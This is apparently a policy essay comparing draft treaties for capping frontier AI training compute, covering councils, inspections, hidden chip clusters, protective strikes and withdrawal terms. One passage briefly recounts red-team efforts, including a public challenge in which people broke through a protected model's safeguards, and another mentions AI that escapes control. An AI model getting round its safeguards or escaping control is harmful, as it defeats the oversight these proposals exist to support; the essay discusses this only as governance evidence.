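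Test results can also be hard to interpret. Scholefield and colleagues cite a researcher, Righetti, who points out that a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make one with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty, would instead require developers to provide evidence that a model is safe.

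The burden of proof matters most when a test is inconclusive, because development continues if auditors have to prove danger but stops if the developer has to prove safety. A treaty that only mentions "unacceptable risk" does not assign this burden, so each institute could assign it differently.

The full drafts avoid the problem above 10²⁴ FLOP because they presume that any unauthorised run over that limit is an attempt to build superintelligence. Below the limit, officials could still pause a run for "worrisome" capabilities or behaviours, which neither draft defines.

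### Who decides and who carries out the rules

The two full drafts have almost the same limits but very different institutions.

| Clause | Book's draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China at first |
| Most council decisions | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Approval of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Automatic after 30 days unless the agency objects or asks for more time | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
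| Details of declared runs | Confidential unless the agency finds a breach | Shared with the United States and China |
| Inspection of a suspected site | Majority of the council | Consensus of the council |
| Amendments | No party may object | The council decides for everyone |

The coalition draft gives the two powers more reason to join, because neither could be outvoted. But it lets either of them veto an inspection of its own secret data centre. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Even with that rule, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. The two governments would therefore have to rely mainly on their own intelligence and on routine visits to declared sites.

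Under the book's draft, eight of the fifteen council members could approve an inspection in the United States or China. This would be a better check on both countries, but it would make them less likely to ratify.

Both drafts let the head of the technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the coalition draft, a disagreement between the United States and China would leave the written cap in place, so neither could relax it alone. But as methods improved, the same cap would permit more capable models, and a government that wanted looser limits could block every reduction.

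All four proposals need national governments, since only they can order a company to stop or prosecute its managers. The book's draft gives most monitoring to the new agency, while the coalition draft leaves much of it to the parties, coordinated by the technical body. Belfield's system depends most on national law. The conditional treaty would give AI safety institutes, which now mostly test and advise, the power to pause development. Their governments would probably have to pass laws to allow this.

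### States that stay outside

Belfield would deny state-of-the-art chips to countries without certified regulation. The full drafts go further and, by default, would bar parties from selling AI chips or the machines that make them to any non-party, and would allow only parties to own large clusters.

A party could also take "protective actions" against any country, including a non-party, if it had credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber attacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Scher et al. both describe them as a last resort, ban permanent occupation and require a public explanation. The council would review an action only after it was taken. Under the coalition draft's consensus rule, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

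Both drafts cite the right to self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and many international lawyers would deny that a training run counts as one. Parties could promise not to retaliate against one another, but that promise would not bind non-parties. A strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against grave threats whatever a treaty contains, and that clear conditions improve deterrence and make abuse less likely.

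### What inspectors could see

Inspectors can count chips, visit data centres and compare what they find with sales records. Satellites can also detect large sites by their cooling equipment, power lines and heat. The table uses training times from Scher and colleagues. The power figures assume 700 watts per chip and leave out cooling.

| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Chance of finding the cluster |
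|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Very high |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Probably high |
| 1,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Possibly quite low |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Low, but exempt from monitoring |

These times assume that each chip performs almost 10¹⁵ operations per second. With a more cautious estimate of 4 × 10¹⁴, they would be about 2.5 times as long.

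A 100-chip cluster would have cost about $3 million at 2025 prices, so many universities and small companies could afford one. Both drafts require parties to register every cluster above 16 chips within 120 days. But in their appendix's timetable, Scher and colleagues expect authorities to need until the second year to register the smallest clusters. If a treaty treated each unregistered cluster as a serious breach, many honest governments could be in violation at the start.

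A low cap prohibits more of the dangerous runs, but it is much harder to verify because fewer hidden chips are needed to exceed it. Suppose inspectors found 99 per cent of the chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China, and the remaining 6,600 were in one place. At Scher and colleagues' rate, those chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under two days, but would need almost six months to reach 10²⁶. Belfield estimates that a frontier run in 2030 might need tens of millions of chips and five gigawatts of power, which would be practically impossible to hide.

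#### Use, research and people

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to check what its chips are doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could require slow cables that make large training runs impractical. They could also rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. Chips might eventually report their own use securely, but Scher and colleagues expect that to take another two to five years of development. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

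It is harder to check whether a company is using an existing model for prohibited research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved since then, so a treaty signed now would need closer supervision of how people use them.

Research on new AI methods may leave almost no physical trace, since a few people could do it on ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to interview and contact regularly. But millions of people have basic training in AI, and governments could not track them all. The drafts therefore rely on whistleblowers, and would require parties to protect them and offer them asylum.

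A treaty that limits only the largest training runs could work with a fairly small membership, because few countries have the data centres for them and other states could watch those sites from space. But a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would need almost every state to take part, because a $3 million cluster could be anywhere and only local authorities can search for it. The strictest proposals would therefore need both tight control by two powers and active help from nearly all other states, which would have no vote under the coalition draft.

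### How a state leaves, and how the limits end

Most treaties explain how one party can leave, but a limit on AI also needs a way to end if developers learn to build more capable systems safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how eight existing regimes handle this, counting the ozone convention and the Montreal Protocol as one.

| Regime | Duration | Notice to leave |
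|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years, ending it for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Ozone agreements, 1985 and 1987 | No end date | 1 year, after an initial 4 years |
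| START nuclear arms treaty, 1991 | 15 years, renewable | 6 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No end date | 1 year, after an initial 3 years |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months |

Finke lists the notice period for withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty as six months, but the treaty's text requires three. None of the eight regimes sets specific criteria for ending the regime entirely, such as proof that the danger has passed.

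Both full drafts would last indefinitely and let a state leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. During those months, it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Afterwards, other parties could still take protective actions against it. Leaving would therefore not free a government from the treaty's limits, which might discourage it from joining.

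Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions: a record of success in preventing misalignment, expert agreement on the methods, strong controls on misuse, and a development project under global monitoring. They expect the halt might have to last decades.

#### Five years first, conditions later

Finke proposes capping training compute for five years while a new organisation proposes conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. Finke assumes the parties would be China and the NATO countries. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end.

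Finke borrows the ozone convention's approach of leaving details until later, but would impose the limits at once because AI is advancing too quickly to go unrestricted during the research.

The new organisation would find it hard to judge when to relax the cap. In one Anthropic test, people spent a total of about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system answer ten harmful questions, and nobody got it to answer all ten. But in a later public challenge, several people broke through every test within five days. A condition based on the first result would have allowed the cap to be relaxed too early. The absence of accidents would also be weak evidence that relaxing the cap was safe, since the cap itself might have prevented them. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could also cause an accident deliberately.

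Under Finke's plan, a government that wanted to resume development could refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Under the coalition draft, by contrast, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to lift them. Which risk seems worse depends mainly on how dangerous one expects the next generation of models to be.

#### Why four months' notice

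Finke bases the four-month notice period on how quickly a non-party with enough chips for a training run at the limit could build a data centre. In the data Finke used, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months. A party that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to train a larger model by the time the non-party was ready. Finke adds that four months is shorter than most notice periods, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in an earlier study.

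This reasoning assumes a cap close to the size of current frontier runs. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider could reach the cap in days with chips it already had, so the time needed to build a data centre would matter much less. The 12 months in the full drafts are instead meant to give inspectors time to remove the departing state's chips. Finke would drop the right to withdraw if no capable state remained outside, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. But that treaty ended after Japan gave notice in 1934, so it is limited evidence that parties can do without a right to withdraw.

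### Objections and replies

Many people expect rivals to cheat. The treaty needs strict verification because some leaders will think that the danger of superintelligence is exaggerated or that their own scientists can manage it. If every leader believed that superintelligence would kill everyone, none would have a reason to build it in secret, and the treaty would need little enforcement. Inspectors would probably find a large secret project, but small clusters and new methods are harder to rule out.

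A state could also break the rules openly. With 100,000 H100s and no inspectors, it could complete a training run a thousand times larger than the cap in about four months. Scher and colleagues considered destroying all AI chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because the world would lose the use of existing models, and they hope that monitoring and the threat of enforcement will be enough. That threat would be much weaker if the United States or China broke the rules.

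**Lost benefits.** A long halt could delay medical discoveries and economic growth, and Scher and colleagues accept that it would mean giving up beneficial capabilities and the American lead. They answer that people could keep using existing models and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least that probability to an extremely bad outcome once AI could outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower one. Someone who thinks the risk is far below 10 per cent, or that a halt would do little to reduce it, could reasonably prefer the conditional treaty, which stops only the models that fail an audit.

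Inspection powers could also be abused. Under the coalition draft, American and Chinese officials would review training code at sites in other countries, receive all the technical body's information and interview researchers. The book's draft would even allow monitoring of some researchers' whereabouts. A government could use such powers to steal trade secrets or harass critics. As safeguards, inspectors could not take data or storage devices from a training site, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changed the limit. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a much greater threat to freedom. Even if they are right, governments would still have to show that less intrusive powers could not prevent that outcome.

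Another objection is that domestic rules must come first, because a government that cannot supervise its own developers can promise little to other governments. Ball's proposal for private certifiers, for example, is designed for one country. Belfield's plan largely accepts this objection. Companies would first give notice of frontier training runs and assess their risks, then improve security and report how they use large data centres, and eventually seek permission to release high-risk models.

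Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual path. The United States and China would begin with joint declarations, then set up secure communication channels and notify each other of large training runs, and only then negotiate limits. The incident channel the two countries announced in September 2026 would be an early step. Domestic law does not always have to come first. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention before it passed its implementing law in 1998. Waiting also makes control harder, because more chips spread each year, and once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments have to control its use as well as new training.

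Critics of *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and others for international limits on advanced AI, say Chinese politics could make the plan fail. China's government can order a company to stop training, but it could also order a secret project, and no independent court or free press would be likely to expose it. Its leaders might see foreign interviews with Chinese scientists, and asylum for those who reported violations, as an attempt to weaken the state. They may also suspect that any limit is meant to stop China from catching up.

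The coalition draft addresses some of these concerns by giving China a veto and its own inspectors, and by holding American companies to the same cap. China has also accepted routine international inspections of its chemical industry for many years. These measures would not reveal a small secret project, so other governments would still have to judge whether they could detect enough. China would also have doubts about the United States. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, and in 2002 President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, an agreement of unlimited duration that an earlier president had signed with Moscow.
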